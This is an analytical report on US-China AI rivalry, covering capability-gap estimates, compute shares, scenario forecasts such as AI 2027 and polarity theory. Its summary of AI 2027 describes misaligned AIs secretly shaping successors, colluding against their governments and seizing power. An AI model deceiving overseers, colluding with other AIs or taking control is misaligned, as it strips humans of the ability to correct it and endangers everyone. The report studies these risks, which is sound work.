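# Two-Power AI Scenarios: The United States, China and the Risk of Preventive Conflict

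## What a two-power AI world means, and how the United States and China stand

A two-power AI scenario describes a near future in which two blocs, led by the United States and China, each have AI systems at or near the most advanced level in the world, and each fears what the other would do with a lead. Forecasters and strategists use such scenarios to study whether this world would be stable. They worry most that one side could attack the other's AI projects before they mature, or threaten to attack them to hold the other back.

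Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI far better than people at nearly all of them. Neither definition has a sharp boundary. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, measure AGI against the most competent humans, and they report that many people now expect it within a decade while a few think it is already here. Strategists care about AGI mostly because superintelligence could follow soon after, if AI systems can do AI research and each generation helps build a better one. A country that is a few months ahead when that process takes off might gain an advantage much larger than its original lead.

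The extreme case is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others and keep doing so. Scholars dispute whether AI could give any state such a lead. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against a superintelligent opponent. They also cite others who expect spying to reduce any lead. But a government that believes its rival is about to gain a decisive advantage may act on that belief even if it is wrong.

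Polarity is the number of leading powers in the world. A unipolar world has one, a bipolar world two, and a multipolar world three or more. The world can be bipolar in AI without being bipolar in other respects. For example, Russia has thousands of nuclear warheads but no AI model near the frontier. Compute means the chips and computing capacity that train and run AI. Analysts often measure it in "H100-equivalents". One H100-equivalent is the processing power of a single H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

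A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from growing stronger later, when no assault by the rival is imminent. In June 1981, Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, a nuclear reactor that Iraq had not yet put into operation. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, but Israel's government feared that the reactor might someday help produce one. A preemptive attack comes when the attacker thinks the rival is about to strike. In June 1967, Israeli aircraft destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground after Egypt had massed troops in Sinai and Israel's leaders had concluded that war was close. Historians still argue over whether Egypt would have attacked. An attack on an AI project would nearly always be preventive, because a model that is still being trained does not pose an imminent threat. Some writers call both kinds of attack "preemptive", which makes preventive attacks sound more urgent and easier to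 excuse.

### How many months behind

The best documented estimate of the gap between American and Chinese AI comes from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had yet evaluated, and put the model about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI, 2026).

CAISI used a method from exam statistics that treats each AI model as a student and each test task as an exam question. A model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is the S-shaped logistic function, so a model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, which gave each model a single score. It then plotted the best American and the best Chinese scores against release dates,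 drew a trend line through each group, and measured the gap in time between the lines. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about as well as GPT-5, an OpenAI model then some eight months old.

DeepSeek's own results are more favorable to China. On the benchmarks the company chose to report, V4 matched American models that were only two months old. The choice of tests accounts for the difference. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of hard science questions, V4 scored 90% against 96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite software tools in another programming language, it scored 44% against 78%. Developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or not, but not to tests they have never seen. CAISI is part of the US government, which has a stake in the result, but it committed to its benchmarks in advance, which removes the easiest way to bias the comparison.

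Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the industry, combines many benchmarks into one index. On that index, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. For early 2026, Epoch AI instead measured how far the best open-weight models (those that anyone can download and run) trailed the best closed ones, and found a gap of four months. That is a fair proxy for China's lag, because Chinese firms now make the leading open-weight models. CAISI (2026) judged that one of them, GLM-5.2 from the Beijing company Z.ai, was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out.

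The four-month figure is uncertain. It reflects a gap of 8 index points, but Epoch AI had found the frontier rising by 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that rate 8 points take almost seven months. Either the frontier sped up in 2026 or the estimate depends on the method. The method can matter because the frontier rises in jumps as labs release new models. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous newsletter writer scaling01 explains that matching a Chinese model with the next American model above it makes the lag look too short, while matching it with the next one below makes it look too long. CAISI instead compares smooth trend lines, the method scaling01 prefers.

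The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten the leading public models of Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding (building the visible part of websites) in a ranking by the evaluator Arena. A week later, CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, published tests of the model's hacking ability in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In a set of 41 real browser flaws, it never managed to run its own code on the target, which the best American models did on about 20. The hacking tests matter more than the coding ranking for judging the risk of war. The British institute's wider estimate, as The Decoder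 reported, is that open models lag by four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025.

The figures from autumn 2026 disagree even more. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in the state newspaper China Daily, quoted Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, who puts the gap at two to three months. It also cited Bloomberg Intelligence analysts, who found that the performance gap had shrunk from 9% in May to about 3% after a September release by DeepSeek. Stanford's AI Index had put the gap at 2.7% in March, two months before Bloomberg's 9%, so the two clearly measure different things, and neither can be converted into months. By contrast, Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) warned on 27 November that Chinese models could lag by up to nine months, partly because of American export controls and a crackdown on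 copying.

A gap of four to eight months is a reasonable reading of these estimates. The lower numbers come from tests a developer chose or from one academic's judgement. All the estimates compare released models, but a government afraid of its rival's lead would care most about unreleased ones. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles". They think this is dangerous because two governments could each conclude from the same evidence that they are the stronger side, and enter a confrontation expecting to win.

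### Compute, and who makes the chips

The gap is far wider in hardware. Using customs records and production data, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. China's share is lower when measured by ownership. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the total at the end of 2025. It estimates how many chips of each type the makers sold, then divides them among buyers using company accounts, analysts' estimates and capital spending. An older Epoch estimate, quoted in Tao (2025), *China's AI compute centers*, gave China roughly 15%.

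The 5% leaves out smuggled chips and the capacity that Chinese firms rent in other countries, which American export rules generally permit, as Epoch AI notes. Epoch's median estimate of smuggling is 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, within a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Google's 5 million are about a quarter of the world's total, which implies a total near 20 million, so the smuggled chips would add about three percentage points to China's share, or eight at the top of the range. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat Chinese computing figures as lower bounds because the data cover only verified systems. Even so, only an enormous undercount would bring China anywhere near the American share.

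China is not about to catch up by making its own chips either. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that new computing capacity is doubling every nine months, so each side's share depends heavily on what its suppliers ship now. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce 1.5 million of them in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Adjusted for processing power, that is 880,000 H100-equivalents against 23 million, so Huawei's output would be less than 4% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI estimated Huawei's number by adding up how many chips each of its memory sources could support. The comparison probably overstates Huawei's position, because its software gets less out of the same hardware. But Nvidia sells worldwide, so not all of its output goes to the United States, and Washington has recently allowed it to sell China one of its stronger chips, the H200.

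Neither country makes its chips entirely by itself. Nvidia designs its processors in California, but TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that almost all the computing power behind AI models depends on TSMC. America's lead therefore depends on an island that China claims. Huawei relies on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC for processors and increasingly on another Chinese firm, CXMT, for high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Memory limits Huawei's production more than processors do. Its best chip of 2025 contained processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea, and Epoch expects Huawei's stockpile of such parts to run out in 2026. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

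China is only months behind with perhaps a tenth of the compute, partly because most AI compute probably goes to uses other than frontier research. As Epoch AI points out, this means national totals exaggerate the gap between frontier projects. Copying may also help explain the short lag. *Sharper* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes Chinese developers gaining unauthorised access to American models and extracting their abilities, a technique called "adversarial distillation". The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of doing this to Anthropic. If copying explains much of China's progress, the short lag is little guide to whether China could ever take the lead, since nobody overtakes a rival by imitation alone. If Chinese labs have instead learned to get more from less compute, the compute shares overstate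 America's safety margin.

### Are there really two actors?

Private companies, not governments, build the AI models in both the United States and China, and they compete with other companies in their own country. This report has so far simplified by treating each country as one player with one plan. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American frontier champions with a changing group of dozens in China. Five American companies own 71% of the world's AI compute, by Epoch AI's count, and Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of theirs from companies like these. Z.ai is listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. A leader who wanted to halt either country's AI development would first have to decide which company to stop, and that company's competitors would keep working.

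Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that the model learns in training, nobody can recall them. Governments and companies in third countries, as well as American firms, can run the model on their own machines, modify it and build on it. A Chinese advance that Moonshot or DeepSeek gives away is therefore hard to call a Chinese lead, and bombing the laboratory that produced it would not stop others from using it. Open weights also let states with no frontier lab of their own stay within months of the frontier, which looks more multipolar than bipolar.

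Still, the two-bloc picture has some basis. Governments decide which chips cross borders, and American export controls have already shaped what Chinese firms can build. In an emergency, either government could commandeer a company or its data centres. In 2024 a commission of the US Congress recommended a programme to reach AGI first, modelled on the wartime Manhattan Project to build the atomic bomb. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. The two-bloc picture therefore fits the hardware well but the models rather badly, though it would fit the models much better if the firms stopped publishing their weights or the governments took over the leading projects.

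### What kinds of evidence there are

No state has attacked another's AI programme to keep it from reaching AGI, so people who assess the risk have to rely on indirect evidence. Detailed scenarios make assumptions explicit but cannot show that events would follow them. Political scientists apply theories of power and war based on states with armies and territory, whose relative strength usually shifted over decades. The case for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed form of deterrence in which rivals would sabotage any bid for AI dominance, relies on an analogy with nuclear weapons. Engineers can say what an attacker could see or damage, but not whether a president would order the attack. Past attacks on nuclear programmes hit reactors and centrifuges, which are harder to copy than an AI model's files. War games present players with the relevant dilemma, but nothing real is at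 stake, and governments have strong reasons to bluff about what they would do.

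## Scenario forecasts that assume two rival AI powers

A scenario forecast is a story about the future that dates its events and gives enough detail for readers to dispute individual steps. The best known one about AI, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), was published in April 2025. It follows an American and a Chinese AI project almost month by month until AI is running the world. Its lead writer, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher who runs a small forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. Rodriguez and Cox report that the scenario's millions of readers include Vice President JD Vance.

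The writers started from the present and repeatedly asked what would happen next until they reached an ending. They threw the result away and started over many times. The ending they found most plausible is a disaster, so they added a more hopeful one that branches off from the same crisis.

### The theft in AI 2027

The two leading companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China, are fictional. In mid-2026 DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain, and China has 12% of the world's AI compute. Both numbers are fairly close to real-world estimates. China's leader, who has distrusted software companies until now, starts to nationalise AI research. Almost half of the country's AI compute goes to a collective led by DeepCent, and over 80% of new chips go to a guarded zone beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant. Some Party members talk of blockading or invading Taiwan to take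 away the West's advantage in chips.

China's intelligence agencies plan to steal an OpenBrain model. They may get only one chance, because OpenBrain will notice the theft and tighten its security, so they wait for a better model instead of taking the current one. In February 2027 they steal the weights of Agent-2, which makes OpenBrain's algorithmic research three times as fast as it would be without AI. An older model that monitors the network detects the transfer, but China still gets the weights.

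The American president retaliates with cyberattacks meant to sabotage DeepCent. They do little damage, because by then 40% of China's AI compute is in the guarded zone, cut off from outside networks. Both countries move forces around Taiwan. The stolen model speeds up Chinese research but cannot make up for the shortage of chips. By August DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain. AI multiplies DeepCent's research pace by 10 and OpenBrain's by 25, so the gap is more likely to grow than shrink.

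Both governments now consider more drastic steps. The White House could use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry, to give OpenBrain other American companies' data centres. That would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%, compared with DeepCent's 10%. Officials also ask the Pentagon to plan for physical attacks on Chinese data centres, such as missile strikes, as a last resort. In Beijing, doves want to try stealing the weights again, perhaps by getting people inside a data centre. Hawks want to act against Taiwan, where the chipmaker TSMC makes more than 80% of America's AI chips. China would also like an arms control treaty, but American diplomats are not interested.

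### Two endings from one vote

In September 2027 OpenBrain builds Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from the ones its developers tried to give it, and it plans to make the next model loyal to Agent-4. Staff find warning signs but no proof, and a whistleblower leaks their memo to the New York Times. A committee of executives and officials must decide whether to keep using the model. Slowing down would give up the American lead, unless the United States also sabotaged the Chinese project, probably by physical attack, or negotiated a last-minute treaty. Those involved see both options as extreme and unlikely.

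In the race ending, the committee votes six to four to carry on. Agent-4 builds Agent-5, which the company and the government soon trust. DeepCent is now three months behind, and China's leader understands that the United States may soon be able to overthrow him. He offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a pause. OpenBrain's executives ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?" and the race continues. In 2028 each country's AI persuades its generals that the enemy is building terrifying weapons, and both sides arm heavily. A year later the governments agree to replace both AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to serve both nations. But both old AIs are misaligned, and the deal serves them instead. Consensus-1 waits until robots can run the economy without people, then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030.

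In the slowdown ending, the committee votes six to four the other way. Researchers shut Agent-4 down and build models whose reasoning they can read, and OpenBrain loses its lead as a result. The president makes up for this by pooling the American companies' compute, which gives OpenBrain five times as much as DeepCent. American cyberattacks and the threat of them slow DeepCent by about 25%, and later by 40%. China wants a mutual slowdown and considers going to war if it cannot get one. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint project and an international regulator, but the talks produce no result. The president decides to race, despite vague Chinese threats of war.

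By April 2028 OpenBrain has a superintelligence that appears to be aligned. In July the Chinese system, which is misaligned, secretly offers to betray its own government in exchange for a share of the resources in outer space. The two AIs agree to this and write a separate peace treaty to show the public. Around 2030 a bloodless coup topples the Chinese Communist Party, and a world government under American control follows.

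The public treaty addresses what political scientists call a commitment problem, the inability of a rising state to bind itself not to use its future strength. Each country gradually replaces its AI chips with new ones that can run only Consensus-1, whose first priority is to enforce the treaty. If one side cheats when the replacement is 30% complete, it has to fight that 30% of its own infrastructure as well as all of its rival's. Either country could still hide a few data centres, but its own converted systems would search for them.

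### Why nobody bombs a data centre

Neither ending includes a physical attack on an AI project. The United States has little reason to start a war while it is winning, but China's restraint is harder to explain. In the race ending, China's leader fears for his regime and has his best offer refused, yet he still does not move against Taiwan. Kokotajlo and colleagues give no clear reason. Perhaps a blockade would come too late in a race that lasts only months, since it would stop the supply of new chips but would not affect those already installed. An attack on American data centres would work faster but would mean war with a nuclear power.

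The rivalry finally ends with a treaty that only superintelligent AI could design and enforce. Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that anyone who can align a superintelligence to a list of rules can also align it to a treaty. That is plausible, but nobody can do either today. In the slowdown ending, the treaty arrives about eleven months after the White House asks for strike plans, so peace depends on both governments holding back for nearly a year without such a treaty. That ending also depends on solving alignment within a few months.

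The outcome depends on whether the leading AI is aligned, and the size of the American lead has little direct effect on it. The United States is ahead of China through most of both branches, but in the race ending Americans die along with everyone else. The lead matters indirectly, because fear of losing it is the main argument against slowing down.

### How the dated predictions have fared

Many of the scenario's predictions are specific enough to check. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found in February that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. For example, the scenario predicted that AI agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The group was grading its own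 predictions, and the result depends on the averaging method. Averaging across individual predictions gives 75% or more, but nearly half of them were about compute, so the group preferred to average by category. In July 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the overall figure to about 75%.

The title of *AI 2027* overstates how firmly its writers expected 2027. Co-writer Eli Lifland said on episode 50 of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2026) that the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median was later, though the team still considered 2027 one of the most likely years. Their forecasts moved later still during 2025, then earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

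The biggest change came in November 2026, after METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, if this is right, the speed-up from AI is five months ahead of the scenario. They all now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows things down. They define a superhuman AI researcher as an AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reports other experts saying that superintelligence itself may come as soon as next year.

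That estimate is uncertain, however, and METR would not be surprised by any speed-up between 1.3-fold and threefold. In the scenario, AI speeds up algorithmic research 1.9-fold by the end of 2026. Algorithms account for about half of all progress, so overall progress should be roughly 1.45 times as fast as without AI. At the bottom of METR's range, actual progress would therefore again be behind the scenario.

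The geopolitical predictions have a mixed record. In a mid-2026 review, the AI Futures Project judged the six-month Chinese lag basically right and 12% a reasonable estimate of China's share of compute. But China had not merged its AI companies or, as far as the group could tell, made acquiring compute a national priority. Kokotajlo and colleagues also imagined OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its domestic competitors, whereas the AI Futures Project found a lead of zero to two months among the top American companies.

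These errors matter for assessing the risk of attack. In the scenario, much of China's compute is at a single site, which is an obvious target for America, but no such site exists. China also has only one American company to fear in the scenario, while in reality several are close together. Stealing a model, however, may be easier than in the scenario. The AI Futures Project judged that Anthropic and OpenAI had not reached the level of security that OpenBrain has in the scenario's mid-2026, though they may do better at protecting model weights in particular. The theft in the scenario takes place in February 2027, which is still two months away.

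### Situational Awareness and the Manhattan Project tree

Much of this scenario had appeared in *Situational Awareness*, an essay series that Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. Aschenbrenner projected that compute and algorithmic efficiency would each keep growing about threefold a year, and concluded that AGI by 2027 was plausible. He expected automated researchers to then make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. He also expected the US government to take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028, once officials grasped its military value.

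Aschenbrenner argues that the safety of the outcome depends on the size of the American lead. With a lead of a year or two, the United States could spend some of the time on safety and offer China a deal from a position of strength, but with only a month or two it would have to rush. His hopeful outcome therefore depends on American labs protecting their weights and research secrets from Chinese spies, which he urged them to do. The crisis in *AI 2027* begins with a failure of this kind, when China steals a model.

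Events have undercut that assumption. Aschenbrenner expected freely available models to fall behind as companies stopped publishing their methods, but Chinese open-weight models have stayed within months of the frontier, perhaps with the help of distillation. Securing the weights against theft would not have prevented this. If the United States cannot keep a lead of more than a few months, Aschenbrenner's reasoning leads to the case he considered dangerous.

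Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued against a US government "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the paper that proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They drew a tree of possible outcomes that branches on whether China sabotages the project, whether the project outpaces China's, whether its staff keep control of the intelligence recursion (AI systems designing their successors with no human in the research loop), and whether the result is a superintelligence or a decisive weapon.

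In one path that worries them, China does not sabotage the project and the United States pulls ahead and keeps control, but no superintelligence or superweapon results. Although the balance of power hardly changes, Beijing still treats the attempt as a bid to dominate the world, and the two countries end up in a severe confrontation. If the Americans lose control of the recursion instead, the worst result is human extinction. Hendrycks and his co-authors call extreme escalation the typical outcome, but their tree gives no probabilities for its branches, so "typical" cannot mean "most likely".

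The tree exposes a gap in Aschenbrenner's plan, since China can react before the project succeeds. But the tree's conclusion holds only if Beijing knows about the project and believes it might work. A government that thought superintelligence was decades away, or saw the project as just another industrial subsidy, would have no reason to risk a war over it.

### Futures that come in sets

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a RAND report by Pavel, Ke and colleagues, sets out eight possible futures rather than one. A RAND newsletter item, *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025), highlights two of them. In "Cold War 2", many organisations develop AGI, which strengthens America's rivals, above all China. In "The New '90s", development is centralised, and the United States may pull ahead as it did after the Soviet Union collapsed.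 In "The Corked Bottle", as Geopolitic.ro (2025) describes it, a large-scale AI malfunction leads the world to halt AGI development.

"Cold War 2" and "The New '90s" differ in how widely the ability to build AGI has spread. Today's open-weight models and the short lags behind leading developers look more like "Cold War 2", where the ability is widespread. In "The New '90s", a rival would have a reason to attack a few leading sites, because damaging them could in principle set everyone back. The same attack would not do so in "Cold War 2" because too many others could build AGI.

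Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, and T. Feldman take a similar approach in their Foreign Affairs essay *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They consider three disputed questions with two answers each, which give eight combinations. The first is whether AI will reach superintelligence or make slower, more uneven gains. The second is whether rivals can quickly copy a breakthrough or will find it harder to catch up. The third is whether China is determined to beat the United States at the frontier, which many are sure of and others doubt.

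*AI 2027* describes an unusual combination of conditions in which both governments expect superintelligence, think a small lead will grow, and race to build it first. A preventive attack makes the most sense under those conditions. If rivals can copy every breakthrough within months, being second is only a small disadvantage, and neither side needs to risk a war to avoid it. If AI progress is slow, governments have time to respond by other means. If China is not racing, Washington has no Chinese project to attack, but the risk of conflict remains because Beijing could still fear an American project and attack it.

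According to Observatorio Global UDLAP, a Mexican university's summary service, Sullivan and Feldman advise governments to choose a base case and then test each policy against more dangerous alternatives. They do not try to predict which combination will occur. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) examines how AGI would affect competition between the two countries if it arrives, also without predicting whether or when it will.

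Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes only two possible outcomes, with access to advanced chips deciding between them. In one, the United States has a commanding lead in AI. In the other, China stays in contention and, as The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* summarises it, authoritarian governments set the rules for the AI era. Anthropic worries that AI will let governments repress their citizens on an unprecedented scale and will alter the balance of power, and it wants the United States and its allies to stay ahead.

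The paper is as much a policy argument as a forecast. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it would gain commercially from measures that hold them back. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a critique in the ChinAI newsletter, compares the company's position to religious dogma and accuses it of ignoring contrary evidence. A deeper problem for anyone worried about war is that Anthropic treats a large American lead as the good outcome, whereas Hendrycks and his co-authors think that trying to get a decisive lead could provoke the attack it was supposed to make impossible. Both could be right if a lead is safe once a country has it but dangerous to acquire.

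| Scenario | Size of lead | Speed of progress | Does an attack occur? | What prevents a physical attack | Assumption that drives the ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | US ahead by two to three months | About a year from automated coding to superintelligence | Theft and a failed cyberattack | US is winning; China bargains; the AIs make a deal | The leading AI is misaligned and nobody stops it |
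| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | None in December 2027, then a growing US lead | Superintelligence by April 2028 | Theft, then cyberattacks that slow China by 25–40% | Restraint, then a treaty written by AIs | A few months are enough to align AI |
| *Situational Awareness* | US ahead by one to two years in the hopeful case | AGI by 2027, superintelligence soon after | Not in the hopeful case | A long lead, then a deal | The US can keep its secrets |
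| *Superintelligence Strategy* tree | Differs by branch | Very fast if the recursion works | Sabotage on some branches | Not starting the project | China reacts to the attempt itself |
| RAND, "Cold War 2" | America's rivals gain | Open | None in the outline | Open | Many developers reach AGI |
| Foreign Affairs essay | Lasting only if copying is hard | Superintelligence or slower gains | Open | Depends on the combination | The answers to three separate questions |
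| Anthropic, two outcomes for 2028 | Commanding US lead, or China in contention | Fast | None in the outline | Open | Access to chips decides who leads |

### What a scenario can prove

A good scenario shows that a chain of events is coherent. *AI 2027* shows how a commercial AI race could lead to strike plans without an irrational leader, which someone could reasonably have doubted before it was published. Each step makes sense to the person taking it, so a reader who finds the result absurd has to identify which step is wrong.

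Lifland told AXRP that the team spent a while on an ending in which the world slowed AI development for longer than a few months and things went well, but could not make the geopolitics seem realistic. In July 2026 the team did publish a story with a long slowdown, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China strike a verified deal and superintelligence is delayed until 2040. But Rodriguez and Cox describe it as what the writers think should happen, and Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes one of them, Thomas Larsen, saying that the world is on track for a "really scary status quo". The team still does not expect governments to choose a long slowdown by default.

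No scenario can show how likely its ending is. Adding detail makes a story more convincing but less probable. A plot with ten steps, each 80% likely given the ones before it, has a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. *AI 2027* has far more than ten steps. Its writers know this, and Lifland put the chance of one important detail, the exact kind of goal the AIs end up with, at perhaps 10% or 20%. The two countries could come into conflict in many other ways, so a low probability for this plot does not imply a low probability of war.

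Agreement between these scenarios is weaker evidence than it may seem, because their writers could share the same mistake about how fast AI can improve itself. Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner both worked at OpenAI, and Kokotajlo and colleagues link to both *Situational Awareness* and *Superintelligence Strategy*. The scenario sets from RAND and Foreign Affairs help because they include worlds in which the shared assumptions fail.

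A scenario can also leave out the most important event if its writer always picks the most likely next step. Lifland gave AXRP the example of a dramatic event with a 3% chance of happening each month. This method would never include it, even though its chance of happening is 31% over a year (1 − 0.97¹²) and 67% over three years. The 3% was only an illustration, and nobody has a reliable number for a preventive attack, but an attack is the kind of event this method tends to miss. Lifland thinks the team should probably have included more surprises. The absence of a strike in both endings of *AI 2027* is therefore weak evidence that a real crisis would end without one.

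## Whether two powers behave more like one or like many

*AI 2027* starts with two AI powers and ends with one ruler, human or machine. Open-weight models push the real world toward many AI powers instead. Political scientists have argued since the Cold War about whether a world with one, two or many powers is the most stable, and each answer implies a different danger.

Scholars who debate whether two powers are more stable than many have not always meant the same thing by "stable". Deutsch and Singer (1964), in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, defined a stable system as one in which no nation becomes dominant, most states survive and no large-scale war breaks out. Kenneth Waltz, their main opponent, later called a system stable if it has no world government and its number of great powers stays the same. By either definition, the system would not be stable if one country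 used AI to dominate the world, even without a war.

### The case for two

Waltz made his case in a 1964 article, *The Stability of a Bipolar World*, and developed it in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). When several great powers face a threat, each can hope that another will deal with it, as Britain, France and the Soviet Union did with Nazi Germany in the 1930s. When there are only two, neither can leave the other's moves for someone else to deal with, so each responds quickly and small gains rarely grow into large ones.

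Two dominant powers also depend less on their allies. In 1914 Germany thought it could not afford to lose Austria-Hungary, and followed it into a war over Serbia. In 1949 the United States lost China, the world's most populous country, to the communist side, and about a decade later the Soviet Union lost it too. Neither superpower went to war to get China back, because each was strong enough to do without it. Relying on allies also adds uncertainty, because a great power can count its own missiles but has to guess whether an ally will fight. Waltz (2000) still argued after the Cold War that "uncertainties about the comparative capabilities of states multiply as numbers grow".

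He admitted that two powers that watch each other this closely will overreact. He preferred this to the miscalculation he expected among many powers, because overreaction wastes money on arms and may cause limited wars, while miscalculation can let a crisis grow into a general war.

Only part of this argument applies to AI. Neither government can rely on a third country to deal with the other's AI project, so both have to pay attention. But two powers are enough to produce the uncertainty that Waltz blamed on large numbers. Estimates of China's lag range from two to nine months, and they cover only released models. The United States could do without China in 1949, but it cannot do without Taiwan's chip factories, which makes Taiwan more like Austria-Hungary. Waltz could also rank overreaction as the lesser evil only because he expected it to do fairly little harm, such as wasting money on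 unnecessary missiles. An unnecessary strike on a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start the general war he wanted to avoid.

### The case for many

Deutsch and Singer began by counting the pairs of powers in a system. N powers form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so two powers form one pair, three form three and five form ten. With more pairs, a government has more chances to find that its opponent on one issue is its partner on another, and it is less likely to have all its quarrels with the same country.

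They also argue that each additional power makes war less likely because governments have to divide their attention among more countries. If a government divides its attention evenly in a world of N powers, each of the others gets a share of 1/(N − 1). Each gets all of its attention in a two-power world, half in a three-power world and a quarter in a five-power world. War becomes less likely as this share shrinks if a country has to devote some minimum share of its attention to a rival before the two drift toward war. Additional powers slow arms races for the same reason. With only two powers, each has to assume that every new weapon the other builds is meant for use against it.

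Deutsch and Singer did not think a world of many powers would last forever, because states get eliminated. They still judged tight two-power systems considerably less stable, in both the short and long run.

Deutsch and Singer's arithmetic assumes that governments divide their attention evenly, but real governments do not. A five-power world in which everyone fears the same country is not much calmer than a two-power one. The argument has some force for AI, because bombing one country's data centres achieves little when several others are close to the frontier, as in RAND's "Cold War 2". But five frontier programmes also create five chances for someone to lose control of a superintelligence, a danger that Deutsch and Singer had no reason to consider. In a footnote, they also set aside "any radical changes in the quantity or effectiveness of weapons", and many people expect superintelligence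 to bring such a change.

History cannot settle the dispute because the Cold War is the only clear two-power period in modern times, and it began within a few years of the first nuclear weapons. Nobody can say how much of the peace was due to there being two powers and how much to the weapons. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita found that the number of great powers is only weakly correlated with war, and that the effect depends on uncertainty and on how leaders feel about risk.

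### When the only rival is pulling ahead

Dale Copeland thinks the risk of major war depends on whether one of the powers is in decline, as well as on how many powers there are. In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), he argues that major wars usually begin with a strong state that expects to become much weaker relative to a rival and sees no way to prevent this. Such a state would rather fight now than later, and because of the commitment problem, its rival's promises of restraint do not help.

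Copeland argues that in a world of many powers, a declining state will attack only if it is much stronger than each of the others. Even if it beats its main rival, the war may weaken it so much that a third power can take advantage. He thinks Germany met this condition before both world wars, when it was the strongest military power in Europe but feared Russia's growth. In a two-power world there is no third great power to worry about, so a declining state may attack when it is only roughly as strong as its rival, or even slightly weaker. His examples include Sparta against Athens and Carthage against Rome.

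This reverses Waltz's argument. Two powers may balance each other well while their relative strength changes slowly, but if one starts to pull away, the other has nobody to share the burden with and less reason to hold back.

In AI, the declining power could be China, if the American lead is about to grow, or the United States, if Chinese labs are about to overtake American ones. Neither government can measure the other's best unreleased models, so both could conclude that they are losing, and both would then have the motive to attack that Copeland describes.

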